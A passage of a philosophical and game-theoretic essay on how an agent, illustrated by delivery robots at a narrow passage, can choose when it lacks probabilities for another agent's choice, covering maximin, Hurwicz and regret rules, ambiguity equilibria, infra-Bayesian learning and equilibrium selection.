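Heitzig and Hiller want to prevent agents from using beliefs about what others will do as excuses, though they don't deny that people have such beliefs or that these affect how responsible people feel. In one of their examples, an agent throws a stone at a window without knowing whether someone else has already thrown one. If the agent could plead that the window was probably already broken, a guess about another person would reduce its own responsibility.

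This worry about excuses is reasonable, but it gives little support to the sixth premise. The maker of a delivery robot could let it enter whenever q is above 0.6 and still accept full responsibility for every clash. So even if the fifth step is right about judges, the modeller may still use q to decide. The second premise is a more general claim about what free agents let others learn, and it can be tested against particular cases.

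Suppose the other robot has yielded in 900 of 1,000 recorded meetings. If the modeller had entered every time, and the other robot had behaved no differently, the modeller would have gained 9,000 from the clear runs and lost 1,000 in the clashes, for a total of 8,000. Waiting every time would have brought 2,000. This record is evidence about the next meeting, although a defender of the second premise could object that each choice was free and the next may be different. Two slips in 100 runs on wet paving don't guarantee anything about the next run either, yet nobody concludes that the record is worthless. Hájek makes the same point about people, whose past choices in similar situations are evidence of what they will do now. Records of agents go out of date more easily, which is a reason to give q a range around 0.9 rather than no value at all.

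The second premise is even less plausible for agents that are predictable because they have good reasons. The best friend in Hieronymi's example can predict the person's decision about adopting a child from what the person cares about and which arguments they will find convincing, without having watched anyone adopt before. On List's account, this predictability doesn't make the decision any less free. Likewise, a modeller that knows the other robot ranks a blocked passage last could justifiably set q high at their first meeting.

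The premise looks most plausible for a new agent with no record and unknown goals. Suppose an unknown maker put the other robot on the street this morning. The modeller could use the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Hájek thinks this can be reasonable, for instance when someone in the middle of a maze has to turn left or right. But the result depends on how the modeller lists the possibilities. For example, q is 1/2 if the robot may yield or enter, but 1/3 if the modeller lists entering slowly and entering fast separately.

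With the usual payoffs, the modeller should wait in both cases. But if a clash means a loss of only 3, the threshold falls to 5/13, or about 0.38. The modeller should then enter if it uses the first list and wait if it uses the second, although it knows no more about the robot in one case than in the other. A modeller can always pick a number, and some theorists regard any coherent starting probability as permissible, but a number picked this way would be a weak justification for risking a clash. The modeller does face strategic ambiguity here, because it has no evidence about what the robot will do, not because the robot is free. It has no evidence about the new gate either, and the gate makes no choices.

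### Uncertainty that no probability captures

Freedom itself would produce ambiguity if the laws of physics did not fix even the probabilities of some choices. Aaronson (2013) explores this possibility for human beings in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. He calls it "Knightian freedom", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from ambiguity.

Aaronson's proposal starts from quantum states that nothing has measured since they arose in the distant past. Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* explains that measuring or trying to copy such a state destroys the multiple possibilities it contained, so nobody can secretly read it in advance. Aaronson suggests that some of these states, which he calls "freebits", may also have no well-founded probabilities that we could use. A freebit that reached a brain cell could slightly alter its signal, and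 chaotic activity in the brain could amplify the change until it affected a decision. An observer who knew everything else about the brain would then still lack a probability for what the person was about to do. The proposal is speculative and requires both that freebits exist and that brains amplify them.

The main objection is that ignorance never prevents anyone from using probabilities, since a predictor that knows nothing about a freebit could treat its possible values as equally likely. A reply in the discussion *Quotes and notes on Scott Aaronson's "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine"* describes a superintelligence that knows of two near-copies of Earth in which the same person decided differently, and so gives each decision a probability of 1/2. Someone then points out a third, similar Earth where the person decided as on the second. If the third Earth is similar enough to count,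 the probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3, but nothing determines whether it is. With thousands of freebits, even a slight doubt about this can move the overall prediction very far from uniform. The reply undermines the claim that equal probabilities are obviously correct, but it doesn't show that a predictor can't pick some probabilities and act on them, so whether Knightian uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty remains in dispute.

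Even if Aaronson is right about the physics, the proposal doesn't show that free choices in general lack probabilities. A choice can be predictable and still free, like List's order in the bar. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* makes the same point with a toddler who freely answers "no" to every question, and Aaronson accepts the point. In the discussion *I tend to see Knightian unpredictability as a necessary condition*, he avoids calling Knightian unpredictability "free will", although he thinks it is relevant to what most people want to know when they discuss free will.

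The proposal also gives the modeller no reason to leave q blank for an ordinary robot. Aaronson locates freebits in quantum states because a machine could in principle copy anything else without disturbing it. A robot's program and memory are easy to copy, and a copy that received the same sensor readings would normally do the same thing as the robot. The modeller lacks a value of q for this morning's new robot because it has neither a copy of the program nor a record of the robot's behaviour.

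## Choosing without probabilities for the other's choice

When the modeller meets this morning's new robot and has no value for q, it can't compare the expected values of entering and waiting. It still knows that entering brings either 10 or −10 and that waiting brings 2. Several rules for choosing need only this kind of information, and they differ mainly in how pessimistic they are.

### Rules that need only the possible outcomes

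The worst-case rule, or maximin, ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. The worst outcome is −10 for entering and 2 for waiting, so the modeller waits. Randomising doesn't help, because if the modeller enters with probability p and the other robot enters too, the modeller gets 2 − 12p on average, which is highest when p is 0.

The rule ignores everything except the worst outcome, so the modeller would still wait if a clear run were worth a million. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less extreme rule in 1951. Heitzig, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that he signs as Jobst, describes how it works. The agent finds the worst result W and the best result B that an option could have, and values the option at

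hW + (1 − h)B,

where h is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the agent's aversion to ambiguity. Entering is then worth −10h + 10(1 − h), or 10 − 20h. The modeller should enter only if h is at most 0.4, and at exactly 0.4 the two options tie.

At the passage, this gives the same answer as setting q to 1 − h, but h is not a probability. It is the weight given to whichever outcome is worse for the option under consideration, whatever the other robot does to bring it about. With h at 0.6, the modeller assigns a value of 0.4 both to a bet that pays 1 if the other robot yields and to a bet that pays 1 if it enters. If these values were probabilities, they would have to add up to 1.

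A more serious complaint is that h is arbitrary. A modeller with h at 0.39 enters and one with h at 0.41 waits, though no fact about the other robot favours either value. A defender can answer that h expresses how much the robot's maker will risk for a good outcome, and that the maker can choose it openly, as it chooses a top speed, and take responsibility for it. This is a fair reply, but it means the maker has to make most of the decision, by choosing h, before the rule can be applied.

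Another rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best option, given what the other robot did.

| | Regret if the other robot yields | Regret if the other robot enters | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modeller waits** | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Modeller enters** | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The modeller again waits. If it may randomise, it can reduce its largest expected regret to 4.8 by entering with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 8 and 0.4 × 12 are both 4.8. But if both robots do this, they clash in 16% of their meetings and each averages 2, the same as it would get by always waiting.

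Regret also depends on options that the agent doesn't take. Suppose the modeller could also enter at full speed, getting 20 if the other robot yields and −30 if the other robot enters. The largest regret is now 18 for waiting, 12 for entering normally and 32 for entering at full speed. So the modeller enters normally, although it would have waited if it couldn't go faster. A defender of the rule can say that the modeller now gives up more by waiting. Even so, it is hard to see why adding a speed that the modeller won't use should change its choice.

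### Options first or scenarios first

Heitzig distinguishes two sources of strategic ambiguity. The first is that even if all the agents are rational, several sets of beliefs about one another, or none, may be consistent with their rationality. The passage has this problem because it has two equilibria. The second is that an agent sometimes can't attach probabilities to the others' strategies, because the others may be irrational, too different from it, or free. Freedom is the weakest of these reasons, since a free choice can be predictable, but the other two apply well to a new robot from an unknown maker.

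Heitzig suggests that an agent could handle strategic ambiguity the same way as ambiguity about the physical world, but he finds a problem with the order of the steps. Suppose strategy S is worth 1 in every scenario, while S′ is worth 0 in the worst scenario and 2 in the best. Under Hurwicz's rule, S′ is worth 2(1 − h), so the agent should adopt S if h is above 1/2. But there may be thousands of scenarios, and S′ may be better than S in all but one of them. Heitzig suggests that the agent should perhaps adopt S′ in that case.

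The answer depends on whether the agent evaluates each strategy across all the scenarios and then compares the strategies, or finds the best strategy in each scenario and then chooses among those strategies. Heitzig thinks people often deliberate in the second order, asking what they should do if X is true, then if Y is true, and only then what to do without knowing which is true. He leaves open which order is right, and wonders whether groups should settle such questions of method by a formal collective decision.

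The second order doesn't settle the modeller's choice, because entering is better if the other robot yields and waiting is better if it enters. Counting the scenarios in which each option is better would break the tie only if the modeller divided the scenarios further, and the result would then depend on how it divided them, as with the principle of indifference. Comparing regrets avoids counting, but in Heitzig's case it produces a tie, because the most that either strategy can fall short of the other is 1.

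The case is persuasive probably because one bad scenario among thousands sounds unlikely. If the agent has reason to think the scenario is unlikely, it knows something about the probabilities, and a rule based only on the best and worst outcomes makes no use of this knowledge.

### Sets of probabilities

An agent can use partial knowledge by working with a set of probability distributions. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explains the idea with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A sensible person might rather bet on red than on black, and rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences. The first implies that the probability of black is below 1/3, and the second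 implies the same for yellow, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3.

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they assigned exactly one probability to each event. Ellsberg's bettor breaks one of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, which implies that the ranking of two bets shouldn't depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair lose and both bets in the second pair win. The pairs are otherwise identical, so the bettor's preference shouldn't reverse.

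Someone who accepts the axiom will conclude that the bettor is making a mistake. Formenti defends the bettor with an argument from the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler. They argue that when an agent has neither records nor a real symmetry to rely on, any single probability is arbitrary, and admitting this may be more rational than picking one for the sake of consistency. The argument applies better to a first meeting with an unknown robot than to a meeting with a robot that has yielded 900 times in 1,000.

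Under the rule known as maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set C of probability distributions and values an option at its lowest expected utility over the set:

min over p in C of E_p[u].

If black may have any probability from 0 to 2/3, then under this rule a bet of 1 on red is worth 1/3 and a bet of 1 on black is worth 0. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, so the rule matches both of the bettor's preferences.

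Suppose the modeller has seen a few similar robots and concludes that q is between 0.5 and 0.8. Entering is then worth between 0 and 6. Its lowest value is below 2, so the modeller waits. *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity* (Hartmann and Kelsey, 2024) uses a more flexible rule that combines the lowest and highest expected values, much as Hurwicz's rule combines outcomes. With weight h on the lowest, entering is worth 6(1 − h), so the modeller should enter if h is at most 2/3. The limit was 0.4 without any information about q, so even a rough range for q allows a fairly pessimistic modeller to enter.

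The set can also come from a best guess that the modeller only partly trusts. In one of Hartmann and Kelsey's examples, the set contains every distribution that gives each event at least 1 − δ times its best-guess probability. If the modeller's best guess for q is 0.75 and δ is 0.2, q may be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, entering is worth 2, the same as waiting, so the two tie under the worst-case rule. Weighting the best-guess value of 5 by 0.8 and the worst outcome of −10 by 0.2 gives the same figure. If the modeller fully trusted its guess, it would enter, because 5 is more than the 2 it would get by waiting.

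Critics can object that a set of probabilities is as arbitrary as a single one, because it is unclear why the lower limit should be 0.5 rather than 0.45. At the passage, the exact limit often doesn't matter, because the worst-case rule depends only on whether it is above 0.6. But a small change that crosses 0.6 still reverses the choice. The whole range may also be wrong, which Formenti calls misspecification, as distinct from ambiguity about which member of a set is correct.

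One response is to replace the set's sharp boundary with a penalty. The modeller considers every probability p but adds a penalty c(p) to the implausible ones, and values an option at the minimum of E_p[u] + c(p) over p. Suppose the modeller's best guess is 0.75 and the penalty for a different probability q is k(q − 0.75)². Entering is then worth 5 − 100/k. With k at 100, entering is worth 4 and the modeller enters. With k at 25, values of q far from 0.75 are penalised less, so entering is worth 1 and the modeller waits. This removes the boundary, but the modeller still needs a value for k, which ideally would come from experience.

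### Equilibrium under ambiguity

In an ordinary equilibrium, each agent best responds to a correct probability for what the others will do. Dow and Werlang allowed these beliefs to be ambiguous in 1994, and Marinacci, and Eichberger and Kelsey, later did the same. In the theories that Formenti summarises, an agent's belief is a capacity, which assigns numbers to events as a probability does, except that the numbers for yielding and entering need not add up to 1. If the modeller assigns 0.6 to yielding and 0.2 to entering, the missing 0.2 reflects ambiguity. To value entering, the modeller starts with the worst outcome, −10, and adds 0.6 times the extra 20 it would get if the other agent yields, which gives 2. In equilibrium, the others expect an agent to take only options that are best for it given its own capacity. Lo's 1996 version uses sets of probabilities and the worst-case rule instead.

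To define such an equilibrium, a theorist has to specify how much ambiguity an agent perceives before knowing what the others will do. Hartmann and Kelsey illustrate their solution with an urn of 100 black and white balls. If at least 20 are white and at least 40 are black, the probability of drawing white is between 0.2 and 0.6. If at least 10 are white and at least 50 are black, it is between 0.1 and 0.5. They argue that the amount of ambiguity is the same in both cases, because the colour of 40 balls is unknown. A theorist can therefore fix the size and shape of the set of probabilities and let the equilibrium determine its location. Hartmann and Kelsey prove that such an equilibrium always exists, whatever the players' levels of ambiguity and attitudes to it. It becomes an ordinary equilibrium when each player's set shrinks to a single distribution.

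We can apply this to the passage by giving both robots a best guess, a weight δ and the worst-case rule. In the equilibrium where the modeller goes first, its best guess is that the other robot certainly yields, but it allows for any q down to 1 − δ. Its worst-case expected payoff from entering is therefore 10 − 20δ, and yielding gives it 2, so it enters only if δ is at most 0.4. If δ is above 0.4, neither robot enters, whatever its best guess. Each then gets 2, although one could have had 10 without reducing the other's payoff.

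The main objection to worst-case reasoning is that agents that all guard against the worst can get stuck. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driverless car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. In one ordinary equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits. This is efficient, but if the family crosses after all, the car gets a payoff of −50 and the family −100. If both sides guard against the worst, the car stops but the family still waits.

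Lanzetti and colleagues therefore propose an equilibrium in which each agent guards only against strategies within a distance ε of those the others actually use. When ε is 0, this is an ordinary equilibrium, and when ε is large enough, each agent follows the worst-case rule. For a suitable value in between, the car slows down and the family waits. Finding such an equilibrium is in the same complexity class as finding an ordinary one. In their experiments, moderate caution often raised all the agents' payoffs, an effect they call "coordination via robustification".

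The same effect appears in the passage if the robots randomise. Without ambiguity, each robot is willing to randomise only if the other yields with probability 0.6. They then clash in 16% of meetings and average 2 each. With δ at 0.2, each robot is willing to randomise only if its best guess of the probability that the other yields is 0.75, and in equilibrium that guess is correct. Clashes fall to about 6% of meetings and the average rises to 2.75. The average peaks at 2.8 when δ is 0.25, then falls back to 2 as δ approaches 0.4. Some caution helps because each robot benefits when the other is cautious. Still, the robots would average 6 if they took turns.

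Evolutionary simulations in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* also suggest that sensitivity to ambiguity can help interacting agents, especially when they have to coordinate. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2019), in *Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity*, use sets of beliefs to reconcile caution with reasoning about what others will do. An agent that is certain the other won't choose unreasonably has no motive to guard against such a choice. An agent with a set of beliefs can take the other's reasons into account and still guard against a surprise.

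A cautious agent may also never learn that its caution is unnecessary. Suppose the modeller learns only its own utility from each meeting. Waiting always brings 2 and reveals nothing about the other robot, so a modeller that starts with a wide range for q will keep waiting, even if the other robot yields nine times in ten and entering would bring 8 on average. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because each agent best responds to beliefs that its own experience can't refute.

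*Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Pozzi, 2025) shows that players who perceive more ambiguity are more likely to stick to past behaviour and end up with objectively worse outcomes, even if they are only mildly averse to ambiguity. In an application to contracts, this can shut down a market. Better feedback is one remedy, because Formenti proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer combinations of actions that can persist in this way. At the passage, a camera that recorded whether the other robot yielded would provide enough feedback, provided that robot behaved the same whether or not the modeller entered.

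### Learning about agents too complex to model

A Bayesian learning agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of how its environment might work, and shifts probability towards those that fit its observations. The usual guarantees require the true description to be on the list, which is unlikely when the environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. The strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, so if Alice uses that strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains why the agents can't all avoid this problem by building better models. If two agents had perfect models of each other, each would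 contain a perfect model of itself, which is impossible for a computer of limited size.

A Bayesian agent without the right hypothesis may keep choosing badly, however much it observes. Adapting one of Gelb's examples, suppose the other robot yields once, enters twice, yields four times, enters eight times, and so on. The modeller assumes that q is constant and estimates it by adding 1 to the number of times the other robot has yielded and dividing by the number of meetings plus 2. At the end of every run of yielding, the estimate is exactly 2/3, which is high enough for the modeller to enter, just as the other robot begins a longer run of entering.

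Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to build a theory of learning for such cases. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced it in a 2020 series of posts (see *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*). A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that captures some regularity in the environment and leaves the rest open. The agent values each plan by its worst case within the set, as if an adversary called Murphy picked the environment.

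Gelb uses a bet to show how this can protect an agent. Omega, which predicts well, asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and Bob thinks each has a 1/2 chance of having the answer "yes". Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega foresees his answers and picks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob is right about both questions only one time in four, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, who has a set of probabilities covering every way Omega might pick the question, sees that any bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss by assuming that his answer is linked to the question he gets, so the example counts only against Bayesians who don't suspect such a link.

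In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study how an agent that always considers the worst case can learn. They describe a household robot that can assign fixed probabilities to how objects move but only sets of probabilities to what people do. The robot has many hypotheses, each with its own sets, and has to find out which are true. Appel and Kosoy measure its success by regret, but they define regret differently from the regret rule. If V is the highest average reward that a true hypothesis guarantees, regret after T rounds is T × V minus the agent's expected total reward.

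At the passage, the hypotheses might be that the other robot always yields with probability at least 0.3, at least 0.7 or at least 0.9. The modeller can guarantee itself an average of 2 per meeting under the first hypothesis by waiting, and 4 under the second or 8 under the third by entering. Suppose the true probability changes from meeting to meeting, in a way too complex to predict, but stays between 0.7 and 0.95. The first two hypotheses are then true, so a modeller with low regret will average close to 4 or better in the long run, even if it never learns how the other robot decides.

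This is a good reply to the objections that the agent is too cautious and that the set is arbitrary, because the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open, and experience determines which hypotheses it relies on. For example, a simple learner in Kosoy and Pathak starts with a narrow picture of what each option can lead to and picks the option with the best worst case in that picture. It repeats that option for a block of rounds, 100 if there are 1,000 in all, and widens the picture if the average result falls outside it. The learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and assumes the worst only about what that hypothesis leaves open.

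The approach still needs a true and useful hypothesis. "Yields at least 70% of the time" is easy to write down, but a useful partial description of a busy street may be almost as hard to find as a complete one. The approach can also be hard to compute. Kosoy and Pathak present a faster learner for problems with linear rewards and constraints. Its running time grows only polynomially, and its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. But they also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

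### Keeping to a plan

Agents that use the worst-case rule can also make plans that they later want to abandon. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It has no probabilities for which of two environments it is in. In the one called COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Its four possible plans have these expected values:

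| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The agent should plan to always say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent then reasons from scratch, saying "heads" would yield 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would yield 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

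An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by keeping track of what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails. Under the plan, the tails outcome contributed 0.5 to the expected value in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent adds these amounts to its payoff after heads, weighted by the one-half chance of heads. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

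In general, each hypothesis consists of pairs (m, b), where the measure m gives weights to possible histories and b is a fixed amount of value. After an observation, the agent removes from m the histories that the observation rules out, adds to b the value it expected from them, and rescales the result. Its choice now depends partly on things that could have happened but didn't. Without this dependence, an agent that reasons about the worst case might undo its own plans.

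### What caution costs a learning agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first working agent of this kind, built for simple problems in which it repeatedly picks one of two levers. Given a single pair (m, b) and no ambiguity, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In their main experiment, one lever paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. Some worlds were safe, but in risky worlds the better-paying lever could also bring a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which lever paid better, but none for whether the world was safe. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents and measured how far each fell short of the best policy for the true world.

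| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median shortfall | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent whose probability was badly wrong, but no better than one whose probability was right. In mostly safe worlds, its median shortfall was equal to pulling the worse lever 99 times, about 100 times the Bayesian agent's shortfall. It avoided every catastrophe in those worlds, but the Bayesian agent had few catastrophes there anyway. A maker with good records of which worlds are risky would therefore do better to use them.

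## Assuming that the other agent is rational

Even without the other robot's code or history, the modeller may be able to guess how good each outcome is for that robot, because it knows that the robot was built to deliver parcels. If the modeller also assumes that the other robot is rational, meaning that it always picks a best response to its beliefs, the modeller can try to work out q by considering the choice from the other robot's position. How much it can work out this way depends on what the two agents believe about each other.

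### Options that are never a best response

Suppose the other robot is carrying an organ for a transplant, so that waiting is worth −20 to it. Entering brings it 10 or −10, so entering strictly dominates waiting, meaning that it is better whatever the modeller does. If the modeller knows these payoffs and believes that the other robot is rational, it can set q to 0 and wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the general result that an option is never a best response, whatever probabilities the agent holds, exactly when some other option or random mixture of options strictly dominates it. The result assumes that the agent doesn't think the others' choices depend on its own.

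Longer chains of reasoning need more beliefs. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality game, where the agent that picks the lower number earns a bonus of 4, picking 7 is never a best response. If an agent thinks the other might pick 7, then 6 is a better pick than 7, because 6 earns more against a 7 or a 6 and no less against lower numbers. If the highest pick it thinks possible is, say, 4, then 4 is better than 7 for a similar reason.

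A rational agent never picks 7. An agent that believes the other is rational can rule out a 7 from the other, and the same argument then removes 6 from its own options. To rule out 5 as well, it must also believe that the other agent believes it is dealing with a rational agent. After seven rounds only 0 remains, and the last round requires six layers of belief. A mistake in any layer can greatly reduce the agent's payoff. Against a simple program that always picks 7, an agent that reasons its way down to 0 gets 4, when it could have had 10 by picking 6.

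If the layers never end, the agents have common belief in rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rational agents with this common belief choose only options that survive the repeated elimination. Conversely, every surviving option is rational under some set of beliefs that meets this condition. In two-player games, economists call the surviving options rationalisable, a term from papers that Bernheim and Pearce published independently in 1984.

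At the passage, with the usual payoffs, both options survive because each is a best response to some value of q. The modeller might enter because it expects the other robot to yield, and expect this because it thinks the other robot expects the modeller to enter. The other robot might enter for the same reason. Both are then rational, each believes that the other is rational, each believes that the other believes this, and so on, but they still meet in the middle of the passage and get −10 each.

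### What equilibrium adds

In an equilibrium, the agents' beliefs about each other are also correct. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Brandenburger and Aumann, 1995) shows that two agents' beliefs form an equilibrium if both agents know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know what probabilities each assigns to the other's options. Common belief in rationality is not necessary for an equilibrium, and it is not sufficient either, since the two robots that clashed shared that belief but were each wrong about what the other would do.

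The passage game has two equilibria in which one robot enters and the other waits, and a third in which each robot waits with probability 0.6. In the third, entering and waiting both have an expected payoff of 2, so each robot is willing to do either.

The traditional interpretation is that robots in the third equilibrium actually randomise. Brandenburger and Aumann instead interpret the 0.6 as the probability each robot assigns to the other yielding, even though the other may already have a definite plan. Under either interpretation, a robot that is indifferent between yielding and not yielding has no reason to yield 60% of the time rather than 10%.

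In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi offered a solution in which each agent's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that agent can see. Suppose the value of waiting to each robot depends on its battery and is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3. In equilibrium, each robot enters if its value of waiting is less than about 1.82 and yields otherwise. Neither robot randomises, but an observer who can't see the batteries will find that each yields about 59% of the time. As the range of values shrinks towards 2, this figure approaches 60%.

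The third equilibrium still makes the odd prediction that the other robot's chance of yielding, q, depends on the modeller's payoffs. That chance has to keep the modeller indifferent between its options. If a clash became ten times as bad for the modeller alone, q would have to rise from 0.6 to about 0.93, even though nothing had changed for the other robot.

It is also unclear how agents would come to have correct beliefs before they act. Each robot should play its part in an equilibrium only if it expects the other to do the same. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, concedes that many people will find this reasoning circular. A shared history or culture can give agents the expectations they need, as it does for drivers who have always kept to the right, but two robots from different makers have no such history when they first meet.

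### Choosing between equilibria

Rationality alone is therefore consistent with a q of 0, 0.6 or 1 in equilibrium, and with any q if beliefs may be wrong. Theories of equilibrium selection add a rule for picking one equilibrium.

One such rule picks the equilibrium that everyone prefers. It works in the game HiLo, where two agents get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria, and the rule excludes the worse one, which common belief in rationality doesn't. The rule doesn't help the robots at the passage, because each prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first.

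In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten also consider how much each agent would lose if it alone departed from an equilibrium. In a game like the passage, the modeller multiplies the two agents' losses and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. In the equilibrium where the modeller goes first, it would lose 8 by waiting and the other robot would lose 12 by entering, so the product is 96. The product is also 96 if the other robot goes first, so the rule doesn't settle which robot goes first. But if a clash is worth −30 to the other robot, the product is 256 when the modeller goes first and 96 when the other robot does. The modeller then goes first because it has less to lose from a clash.

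That is a sensible result, but it gives makers a reason to build robots whose payoffs don't penalize collisions, or seem not to. The rule also works only if both robots apply it and know each other's payoffs. When the payoffs are symmetric, any rule that treats the two robots alike must select the third equilibrium, which is worth no more to them than always waiting. To do better, they need something outside the payoffs that distinguishes them, such as which one is heading north.

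### The dispute of 1982

In 1982, *Management Science* published an exchange about whether an agent should look for an equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, examine what follows for game theory if probabilities are an agent's own degrees of belief. They would advise building an agent that uses all its evidence to assign probabilities to the other agent's choices, and then takes the option with the highest expected value. Spohn (1982) took a similar view in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, which treats other people's actions as parts of the possible states of the world, like anything else outside the agent.

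According to *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), Kadane and Larkey observed that no principle of Bayesian rationality specifies how an agent should arrive at its probabilities for other players' choices. Whether another player is rational, what it wants, and whether it thinks the agent is rational are empirical questions. Players who treat them that way may not end up in an equilibrium, which Kadane and Larkey didn't regard as a failure of rationality.

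Kadane and Larkey also argued that an agent playing a game once can deal with the endless layers of belief by averaging over them, because the only opinion that finally matters is the one about what the opponent will do. Suppose the modeller thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the other robot expects it to enter, in which case a rational robot would yield, and a 0.2 chance that the other robot expects it to wait and so enters. Then q, the probability that the other robot yields, is 0.8. If there is also a 0.1 chance that the other robot doesn't optimise and enters regardless, q falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Entering is then worth 4.4, however the modeller arrived at 0.72. Repeated games are harder, since today's choice can change what the other robot does tomorrow. For this reason, Kadane and Larkey think the difference between single and repeated play matters more than game theorists usually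 allow.

Harsanyi's *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) replied that game theory works out what it means to act rationally when all players expect each other to be rational. He argued that rejecting its solutions "amounts to throwing away an important piece of information", that the players are rational and expect this of one another. He also argued that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they are not fully rational.

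Aumann later sided partly with each of them. He agreed that an agent should have probabilities for everything, including other players' choices. But he thought Kadane and Larkey had ignored the fact that a rational player must consider how the other players reason about that player. He thought this led them to conclude that predicting players' choices required a field such as psychology.

His own proposal uses correlated equilibrium, in which a chance device gives each agent a private suggestion, and each does best by following its suggestion if the others follow theirs. For example, a traffic light at the passage could let through a randomly chosen robot, which would give each robot 6 on average. Aumann proved that the agents' choices follow the pattern of a correlated equilibrium even without a device if they share a common prior and it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected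 utility. A common prior is a single set of starting probabilities, so any later differences in opinion come from differences in information.

These conditions limit how often the robots can clash at the passage. A rational robot enters only if it thinks the other will yield with probability at least 0.6. Under a common prior, each robot must therefore enter alone at least 1.5 times as often as the two clash, so clashes can make up at most 1 in 4 meetings. But q can still be anything from 0 to 1, because the two equilibria in which one robot always goes first satisfy the conditions.

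Very little of the result holds without the common prior. Aumann gives an example of a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet each player expects to win 3. At the passage, both robots could enter, each expecting to get 10. In *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Hédoin (2016) says the result depends on a controversial assumption. In *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, Lecouteux (2018) argues that these priors are a mathematical artefact that no player holds, and that the theory therefore describes players who are already committed to an equilibrium.

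Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, try to avoid assuming a common prior. They treat a choice as a bet that the chosen option will do better than the alternatives. For example, by entering, the modeller accepts a bet that pays 8 if the other robot yields and loses 12 if it enters too. An outcome counts as irrational for the group if an outsider could combine the players' bets to make money from that outcome and never lose on any other. Nau and McCardle prove that the remaining outcomes are exactly those that have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. This is an elegant replacement for the common prior, but it rules out none of the four outcomes at the passage, including the clash.

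### Rationality in a machine of unknown design

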